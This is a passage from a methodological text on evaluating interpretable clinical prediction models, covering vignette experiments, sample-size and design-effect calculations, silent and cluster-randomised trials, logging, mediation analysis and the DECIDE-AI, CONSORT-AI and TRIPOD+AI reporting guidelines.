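Some studies reduce the number of participants they need by showing each person the prediction and then the explanation for the same case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, when the prediction was incorrect, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was correct, their accuracy fell from 64.81% before the explanation to 62.04% after it. But the explanation always comes last in this design, so its effect can't be separated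 from the effect of extra thinking time, and people may not want to change an answer they have just given.

Each clinician should see the patients in a different random order, so that fatigue and practice don't affect some patients' results more than others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their strangest apartments last so that an early mistake wouldn't reduce people's trust in the model. That order is useful for studying how people react to a first big mistake, but a real model can fail on its first day of use.

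Training should take the same amount of time in every group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues gave intensive care doctors four practice patients before the 12 that counted. Doctors may need more practice than that to use rules, especially if they have to learn how votes work. A short quiz can show who understood the training, but the main analysis should include those who failed, because hospital staff will include such people too.

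Participants should be clinicians who would use the model in their work. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes because patients' knowledge varies and includes misconceptions. But in a study of clinicians, prior knowledge is part of what the researchers want to test. It can also change the result. In the dermatology experiments in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

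### Deciding what to measure

Van der Waa and colleagues drew on their insulin experiments to make three sets of recommendations for studies of explanations.

Researchers should define what they want to study, such as understanding, and draw a diagram of how they expect one thing to affect another. Existing theories from psychology and philosophy can help. In one study's diagram, rules improve understanding, which improves decisions, while persuasive explanations make decisions worse if the system is sometimes wrong. But the study measured understanding and persuasion in different people, so it couldn't show whether good understanding protects someone from being persuaded by bad advice. A new study should measure both in the same clinicians.

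The task, participants and setting should fit the purpose of the study. A simplified task can be better than a realistic one because it gives researchers more control. A quiet, controlled room is also recommended where possible, but it removes the interruptions and time pressure that may stop doctors from reading the rules on a ward.

Researchers should combine questionnaires with observed behaviour and avoid drawing participants' attention to the explanations, because a clinician who knows that the study is about rules will probably read them more carefully than usual. The invitation could describe a study of prediction software, and researchers could explain the full purpose afterwards. The test of understanding should come after all the decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues also recommend checking for unwanted differences between the displays, for instance with a usability questionnaire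 that shows whether one was easier to read.

### Clinicians and patients both vary

Some clinicians are better than others, and some patients are harder to judge. The analysis needs to account for both. A standard choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct decision = average + effect of the screen + clinician + patient

The analysis estimates the effect of the screen separately for right and wrong predictions. It includes random effects for clinicians and patients, which means it treats the people in the study as a sample from a larger population. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers use random effects when they want their conclusions to apply beyond the people or items they tested. A hospital wants to know about its future patients, not only the 20 in the vignettes. The analysis should also let the effect of the screen vary between patients, since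 rules may help a lot with some and not at all with others.

Recruiting more clinicians can't make up for too few patients. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper about brain imaging, points out that most researchers would object to comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many accept equally small samples of the material they show participants. Jacobs and colleagues had only five patient descriptions, which they reused with different names and ages, and the sepsis study had six. A better design would draw each clinician's 20 patients at random from a pool of 60 or more.

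### How many clinicians?

Suppose doctors make 60% correct decisions with the prediction alone, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70% with the rules. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formula, which for independent decisions is:

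n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 decisions in each group.

But 20 decisions by one doctor aren't independent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between doctors. An ICC of 0.1 sounds small, but it roughly means that if a typical doctor is right 60% of the time, a doctor one standard deviation better is right 73% of the time and one equally far below average 45%. The number of decisions must be multiplied by the design effect:

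design effect = 1 + (decisions per doctor − 1) × ICC = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

Each group therefore needs 353 × 2.9, or about 1,024 decisions, which takes 52 clinicians. All five groups would need 260.

| Decisions per clinician | ICC | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 68 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 52 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 85 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 152 |

Doubling the number of patients each clinician reviews from 20 to 40 reduces the number of clinicians needed by only eight per group. The ICC affects that number more, and researchers rarely know it in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues planned for values from 0.1 to 0.4.

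These figures are for all decisions combined, and measuring the effect of rules when predictions are wrong requires a larger sample. If only four of each clinician's 20 predictions are wrong, the design effect is 1.3, and detecting the same ten-point difference takes about 459 decisions per group, or 115 clinicians. A study with 52 clinicians per group could easily miss a serious increase in over-reliance.

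Two groups of 115 would need 230 participants, about as many as in the sepsis study, which recruited 247 from lists of 1,691 physicians. Five groups of that size would need 575. A team that can't recruit that many should first compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus rules, and test the other screens later.

The formula also ignores the variation between patients. Researchers can allow for it by simulating the experiment many times before they run it. Brysbaert and Stevens review software for this in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (2018). For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people who each respond to 40 items. That number doesn't transfer directly to medical decisions, but it suggests that 1,024 isn't excessive.

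### Letting each clinician see several screens

A study needs far fewer clinicians if each one uses both screens, because differences in skill then cancel out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the design effect falls to 1 − ICC when every cluster contributes equally to both groups. In this case the cluster is a clinician. With an ICC of 0.1, each screen needs 353 × 0.9, or about 318 decisions. If every clinician judges ten patients with each screen, 32 clinicians are enough for the whole comparison, instead of 104. (Their formula is for continuous outcomes, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no decisions.)

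Clinicians can't forget the rules they have seen. A doctor who has learned that a long hospital stay raises the model's predicted risk may use that knowledge even when the rules are no longer shown. The experiment would then underestimate the difference between the screens with and without rules.

Researchers can reduce the effect of earlier rules on later judgments by using blocks. Half of the clinicians judge ten patients without rules and then ten with them, and the other half do the reverse. Comparing only the first blocks avoids this effect entirely, but is much less precise.

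Blocks save fewer clinicians if people's performance changes between them. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain this for hospitals that switch treatments partway through a trial. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

where m is the number of decisions in a block, ρ is the correlation between a clinician's decisions within a block, and η is the correlation between decisions in different blocks. If both are 0.1, the design effect is 0.9, as before. If η is only 0.05, it is 1.4, and the study needs 50 clinicians. If η is zero, switching gives no gain in precision over testing separate people in each block.

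The safest way to test rules is to show each clinician only one type of screen but both right and wrong predictions. The answers clinicians give before seeing the model's prediction are still useful, because they show how accurate each clinician is without the model. According to Rutterford and colleagues, adjusting for this kind of baseline is arguably the best way to reduce the ICC.

### Replacing an opaque model

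To find out whether a less accurate readable model should replace an opaque one, researchers need to compare two groups of clinicians. One group sees the opaque model's predictions with whatever explanation the hospital would normally show, and the other sees the readable model's predictions with its rules. With two more groups, one for each model, who see predictions without an explanation, researchers can estimate how much of the difference comes from accuracy and how much from the displays.

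The patients must be a random sample of those the hospital treats. If researchers gave both groups 16 right and 4 wrong predictions, they would erase the difference in accuracy they want to study. The apartment experiments can't show the effect of such a difference either, because their models were almost equally accurate.

The difference in correct decisions may also be tiny. In the earlier calculation comparing an opaque model with a readable one, it was half a percentage point. Detecting a difference that small would take almost 90,000 independent decisions per group.

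Researchers can make better use of their participants by including extra patients for whom the two models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of patients. The team could take half of its vignettes from that 15%, and then calculate the overall result as

0.85 × score when the models agree + 0.15 × score when they disagree

This makes the estimate more precise where the models could lead to different decisions, but a half-point difference would still be very hard to detect. A hospital may have to settle for evidence that the readable model isn't worse by more than an amount it chose in advance.

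### A protocol for a voting classifier

The following plan tests whether urologists make better decisions when they see the clauses of a Tsetlin machine that predicts bladder cancer recurrence. One group of 115 urologists sees only the prediction, and another group of 115 sees the prediction and the clauses.

1. **Fix the model.** Finish training a version with weighted clauses, and run it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. For each patient, save the prediction, every clause that fired and its weight.
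2. **Choose the patients.** If the model is still right about 80% of the time, select 48 patients with right predictions and 12 with wrong ones. Ask five specialists, who don't see the predictions, to judge the records.
3. **Prepare the screens.** Show the vote totals and up to six clauses that fired: the three with the largest weights for recurrence and the three with the largest weights against it. State how many others fired, and let the doctor open the full list.
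4. **Collect first answers.** Give each urologist 16 patients with right predictions and four with wrong ones, in random order and without the model. Ask whether the cancer will return within three years.
5. **Assign the screens.** Randomly assign urologists to a screen, train both groups for the same time, and have them judge the 20 patients again.
6. **Plant a faulty clause.** Add two patients at the end whose predictions are wrong because of a deliberate fault in the model, mixed with two similar patients whose predictions are right.
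7. **Test understanding.** Ask the urologists to predict the model's output for new patients, and then to rate their trust and the usability of the screen. Tell them about the planted fault before they leave.

The main outcome is the share of decisions clinicians get right when the model is wrong, and the team should register this choice before recruiting anyone. The team should also report the share they get right when the model is correct, because rules that made clinicians reject every prediction would also reduce over-reliance.

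The choice of six clauses is a judgment rather than an experimental finding. The alien experiments used at most ten lines, and a busy urologist would probably read fewer. The team should try three, six and ten clauses with a few urologists who won't take part in the main study, then choose one length for everyone in the main study. It should also record who opens the full list. If hardly anyone does, the experiment will have tested only the effect of showing six clauses and a vote total rather than the whole model.

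The fault has to be in the model, not just on the screen. For example, the tiny machine predicted recurrence for the 71-year-old smoker by two votes to one. Reversing the vote of the clause "stay over three days AND more than three tumours" would change its prediction to no recurrence, by two votes to one. If her cancer did return, both groups would see the same wrong prediction, but only the group with clauses could see that many tumours had counted as a vote against recurrence. In a model with 80 clauses, reversing one vote of weight 1 changes the total by only two, so the team would need a patient with a close vote or a clause with a large weight. The altered clause must also be among the six on the screen.

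In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the scores in the AI's explanations for ten cases without telling the physicians. This tests whether a nonsensical explanation changes how physicians respond to a recommended insulin dose, whereas a reversed clause tests whether they can use a faithful explanation to catch a bad prediction.

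If urologists who see the clauses override the two faulty predictions more often, the team should check whether they also override the two similar but correct ones more often. If they do, the clauses may only have made them more suspicious. One of the two faults should look medically plausible, such as an excessive weight on a clause about smoking, because urologists may catch the reversed clause about tumours and still miss a plausible fault.

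## How can an effect on patients be tested?

Urologists who reject more wrong predictions in an experiment with written cases may not do so in a busy clinic, and even if they do, their patients may not benefit. Testing this means changing the care of real patients, so researchers usually work in stages. They first run the model on live data without showing clinicians its predictions, then let a few clinicians use it under supervision, and finally run a randomised trial.

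### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, a finished model makes predictions about current patients as their data arrive, but clinicians can't see the predictions. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries.

Models can do much worse at this stage than in development. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had shifted. After the team corrected for these shifts, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data.

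With a rule-based model, researchers can also check each rule separately. Suppose a rule gives a 22% risk, but only 40 of the 400 patients (10%) who meet it during the silent trial have the outcome. The rule needs repair even if the model's AUROC is still good. Researchers can count how many rules apply to a typical patient, which shows how much a doctor would have to read.

Silent running can expose rules that depend on information not yet available when a prediction is needed. Clause C149 from the bladder cancer study requires a hospital stay of more than three days. The records of past patients already contained the length of stay, but on live data the clause can't apply until the fourth day. If a urologist wanted a prediction the day after surgery, the model would make it without this clause.

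A silent trial of a model that predicts outcomes over the next three years would take more than three years. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For bladder cancer, this could be recurrence at the first check-up.

This stage is also the last chance to test the rules before they change care. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sepsis warning can start to look wrong once it leads doctors to treat patients earlier and more of those patients survive. A model retrained on these patients could learn that a dangerous pattern is safe, which is how the asthma rule arose.

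Silent running can't show whether clinicians would understand the rules or decide differently because of them. It can show the maximum possible benefit, though, if researchers also record what clinicians did. Suppose they acted correctly for 600 of 1,000 patients, and the model was right about 150 of the other 400. Even if clinicians used its advice perfectly, correct actions could rise by at most 15 percentage points. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most reports focus more on technical measures such as AUROC than on how people would interact with the software.

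### A small study under supervision

In the next stage, clinicians see the predictions and rules and act on them. Ten urologists might use the model for 200 patients over three months, while another specialist reviews each decision before it takes effect. The aim is to find problems, such as a threshold that everyone misreads or a panel of rules that nobody opens during a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places the study of overrides and automation bias at this stage, between silent running and a randomised trial.

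The team can still change the display, for instance by cutting six clauses to three, provided it records what it changed and when. It can also track clinicians' speed and trust each week to see how long clinicians in the later trial will need to get used to the rules before data collection starts.

Such a study is too small to establish safety. If none of the 200 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether a doctor who opened the rules and overrode the model would have done so without them.

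Fosset and colleagues would let some low-risk models with stable performance and good external validation go straight from this stage to routine monitoring. The apartment experiments suggest that showing people how a model works can do harm, so adding rules to a screen deserves its own trial, even though the predictions stay the same and a hospital might consider the change low-risk.

### Why not randomise patients?

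As in the experiment with written cases, doctors should see the same model's predictions in both groups but the rules in only one. The simplest trial would randomise patients, as most drug trials do, so each doctor would see the rules for about half of her patients. But she would remember the rules, and after a few weeks she would also be applying them to patients in the control group.

Suppose the rules raise the share of patients who receive the correct action from 60% to 65%. A trial needs about 1,470 patients per group to detect this increase, by the formula used for the urologists' experiment. If the control patients also get half of the benefit, their share rises to 62.5%. The trial then needs about 5,800 patients per group, and the measured effect will be half the real one.

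In a trial that randomises patients, readable rules would probably influence the control group's care more than opaque predictions would, because doctors can learn a rule and repeat it to colleagues, which they can't do with a neural network. One doctor might tell another, for example, that more than three tumours and a long stay mean high risk. The trial would therefore underestimate the benefit most for the rules that are easiest to learn.

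Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising clinicians, as in the first nausea study, where each patient had one anaesthetist. Where several shifts share the same patients, they need to randomise wards, or whole hospitals if staff rotate between wards.

This also requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to receive similar care. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the trial would need about 2,900 patients on 30 wards in each group. With an ICC of 0.05, it would need about 8,700 patients on 88 wards in each group. That is more than the leaky trial needs, but this trial would estimate the full effect.

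### Parallel, stepped-wedge and crossover trials

| Design | Schedule | What happens to rules that clinicians have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel cluster | Half of the wards show the rules throughout, and the other half never do | Control wards don't learn them unless staff move or talk |
| Stepped-wedge | All wards start without rules and switch to them at different times, in random order | No ward has to unlearn them, but late wards may hear about them early |
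| Crossover | Each ward has one period with rules and one without, in random order | Half of the wards must go back to working without rules they already know |

The crossover design is the most vulnerable because the same wards work both with and without the rules. Suppose wards that start with the rules keep half of the benefit after losing them. Their doctors act correctly for 65% of patients with the rules and 62.5% afterwards, while doctors on the other wards go from 60% without the rules to 65% with them. The average without rules is then 61.25%, so the trial finds a difference of 3.75 points instead of 5. A gap between the two periods, which would let a drug clear from the body, won't make doctors forget the rules.

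A stepped-wedge trial compares each ward with its own past and with wards that haven't switched yet. Fosset and colleagues recommend the design partly because every site eventually gets the tool. In their example, a trial by Manz and colleagues, clinicians received a model's predictions of death together with nudges to act on them. Conversations about goals of care with high-risk cancer patients became significantly more common. Because the predictions and nudges were introduced together, the trial can't show how much either contributed. A trial that introduced rules together with new reminders would have the same problem.

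The effect of rules may also change over time, as clinicians learn them or stop reading them. By the end of a stepped-wedge trial, every ward has the rules, but the first wards have had them for months and the last for a few weeks. An analysis that assumes a constant effect could be badly wrong. A parallel trial is the better default because it keeps its control wards to the end. The stepped-wedge design suits a hospital that has already decided to install the rules everywhere and can only do a few wards at a time.

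Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials are too slow for models that keep changing, and favour adaptive trials that can add new versions and drop old ones. Adaptive trials suit opaque models better than readable rules. If an update changes "more than three tumours" to "more than four", the software applies the new rule immediately, but clinicians who learned the old one may keep using it. Researchers testing readable rules therefore have an extra reason to keep the model fixed until the trial ends.

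### The diluted effect

Patients benefit only if the rules change what clinicians do and the change improves health, so the effect shrinks on the way. Suppose the rules again raise correct actions from 60% to 65%, and the correct action cuts a patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%. Then

fall in mortality = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

Without the rules, 60% of patients have an 8% risk and 40% have a 10% risk, which averages 8.8%. With the rules, the average is 8.7%. These are the sample sizes for 80% power, before allowing for clustering:

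| Main outcome | Without rules | With rules | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 60% | 65% | 1,470 |
| Death | 8.8% | 8.7% | 1.25 million |
| Death, if overall mortality starts at 10% | 10% | 9.9% | 1.4 million |

No hospital group could run the larger trials. Other efforts to improve care face the same problem, as Lilford, Chilton and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*. They calculate that a study of patient outcomes needs about four times as many patients as a study of clinicians' actions, even when the bad outcome happens only after an error. When errors account for a quarter of the risk of that outcome, it needs more than 200 times as many.

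An effect this small can still be worth having. When Lilford and colleagues wrote, Britain's health service would pay roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life. If the rules prevented one death per 1,000 patients and each survivor gained five healthy years, they would be worth at least £100 per patient. Adding rules to an existing screen would probably cost less, even counting the time doctors spend reading them.

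### When is correct action enough?

Lilford and colleagues accept clinicians' actions as the main outcome if other research has shown that the action helps patients, as it has for prompt clot-dissolving treatment after some strokes. Earlier check-ups for everyone who meets clause C149 would qualify only if a trial had shown that they help. In the first nausea study, doctors gave more preventive drugs to high-risk patients, but nausea did not detectably decrease.

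As with the written cases, specialists who can't see the predictions should decide which action was correct. They also shouldn't know which trial group a patient was in. They should judge a sample drawn from all patients, including those the model labelled low-risk, because doctors may neglect patients when the model gives no warning.

Judging thousands of records is expensive, whereas hospitals already record deaths. Lilford and colleagues therefore prefer to measure patient outcomes when researchers expect a large effect or can't easily observe the care itself. Rules alone are unlikely to have that large an effect.

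The trial should still record deaths, complications, missed diagnoses, delays and unnecessary treatment. In a trial of this size, finding no significant difference in deaths would be almost no evidence that the death rates were the same. With 1,470 patients per group, even a serious harm that normally affects 1% of patients would have to affect about 2.3% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An independent committee should therefore review individual cases, especially those in which a patient was harmed after a clinician followed a wrong prediction.

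Patients outside the trial may also be harmed. Lilford and colleagues warn that targets for investigating suspected cancer quickly can draw attention away from other diseases. Readable rules add another risk, because a doctor can remember a rule and apply it to patients it was not meant for, such as those with a more advanced form of the cancer.

### What to log

Software can record much of what clinicians do with the rules:

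- **Opening:** whether the clinician opened the rules, for how long, and whether this was before or after her decision.
- **Display:** the version of the model, the prediction and every rule on the screen.
- **Overrides:** what she did instead, and why. A short list of reasons with space for comments takes less time than a compulsory explanation.
- **Ignored alerts:** warnings that led to no response, recorded separately from those she considered and rejected.
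- **People:** the clinician's profession and seniority, and the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and main illnesses.

The team should review these records monthly. If clinicians open the rules less often, they may have given up on them or may now know them by heart. A short test of whether they can still predict the model's output would help to show which. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate but lose its benefit because clinicians have changed how they work and no longer act on its alerts.

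The main analysis should compare the wards as randomised, including patients whose doctors never opened the rules. Comparing patients whose doctors opened the rules with the other patients would be misleading. Doctors may open the rules mainly for difficult cases, and then their decisions would look worse with rules even if the rules helped. Fosset and colleagues treat overrides similarly in their worked example, counting a patient's outcome whether or not the clinician overrode the alert. Leaving out overridden predictions would remove the cases in which clinicians may have caught the model's mistakes.

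Junior doctors might benefit most from the rules or be most easily misled by them, but such differences are hard to show. If half of the patients have junior doctors, showing that the benefit differs by five points between juniors and seniors takes about four times as many patients as showing an average benefit of five points. Most trials can only find hints of such differences, which later studies can test.

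A trial team can also use the logs to decide when to intervene. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off its alerts for that group, recalibrates the model and runs it silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on. The team should write down in advance what would trigger such a pause.

### Did understanding cause the benefit?

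If wards with rules do better, supporters of readable models will want to say that understanding was the reason. Researchers often use mediation analysis for such claims. In its simplest form, it multiplies two numbers:

benefit through understanding = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the rules raise clinicians' scores on a test of understanding, and *b* is how much correct actions increase with each extra point on that test. If *a* is 20 points and *b* is 0.2, their product is 4, so understanding seems to explain four of the five points gained in correct actions.

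The trial randomised the rules, so *a* is a fair estimate, but *b* may not be because understanding was not randomised. Experienced doctors may score higher on the test and also make better decisions for other reasons. In that case, *b* would be positive even if understanding had no effect, and the analysis would attribute most of the benefit to understanding. Researchers can adjust for years of experience, but not for every difference between doctors.

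It is also hard to choose when to test clinicians, because a test at the end of the trial may measure what they learned from their good decisions, and a test at the start may teach them the rules.

A stronger design would randomly assign half of the wards that see the rules to extra practice in predicting the model's output. If clinicians in those wards then understand the model better and make better decisions, there is much better evidence that understanding improved the decisions, although the practice might also help simply by making clinicians pay attention.

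The trial could also examine which mistakes clinicians correct. Before it starts, a panel could define the kinds of mistake that the rules would reveal, such as a prediction that depends on a faulty blood pressure reading. If clinicians understand the rules, they should correct these mistakes more often than mistakes the rules would not reveal.

### What authors have to report

Three guidelines cover most of this work. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early studies with real patients. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*).

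| Guideline | What it asks about users | What it asks that bears on rules |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | How researchers recruited and trained them, how much they used the system, when and why they departed from its advice, usability and learning curves | How the system presented its output |
| CONSORT-AI | Who the intended users are, and what expertise and training they needed | The model's version and output, how the output fed into decisions, and any analysis of errors |
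| TRIPOD+AI | Who the intended users are, and what expertise they need to handle the data or use the model | The full model, in a form that lets others make predictions for new patients |

None of the three guidelines has a separate item on explanations. DECIDE-AI considered an item on interpretability but left it out, partly because there was no generally accepted way to measure it. Some experts also argued that an output can be useful whether or not anyone can interpret it. DECIDE-AI also left out trust because there was no accepted measure for it.

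TRIPOD+AI comes closest to requiring papers to publish a model's rules, because publishing a rule-based model in full means including the weights and the order of the rules. But it also accepts an interface that lets others run the model, so a paper can comply without printing the rules.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist of 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist to 30 items, so anyone reporting a new trial needs to combine the AI items with the newer list. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials met a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI's requirements, but many omitted the version of the algorithm tested. If a trial of readable rules omitted it, readers would be unable to tell which rules the clinicians saw.

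To fill these gaps, authors should print the rules as they appeared on the screen, state whether they were the model's own or extracted, and give the fidelity of any extracted rules. They should also report how often clinicians opened the rules, how well clinicians understood them, and how often clinicians acted correctly when the model was right and when it was wrong.
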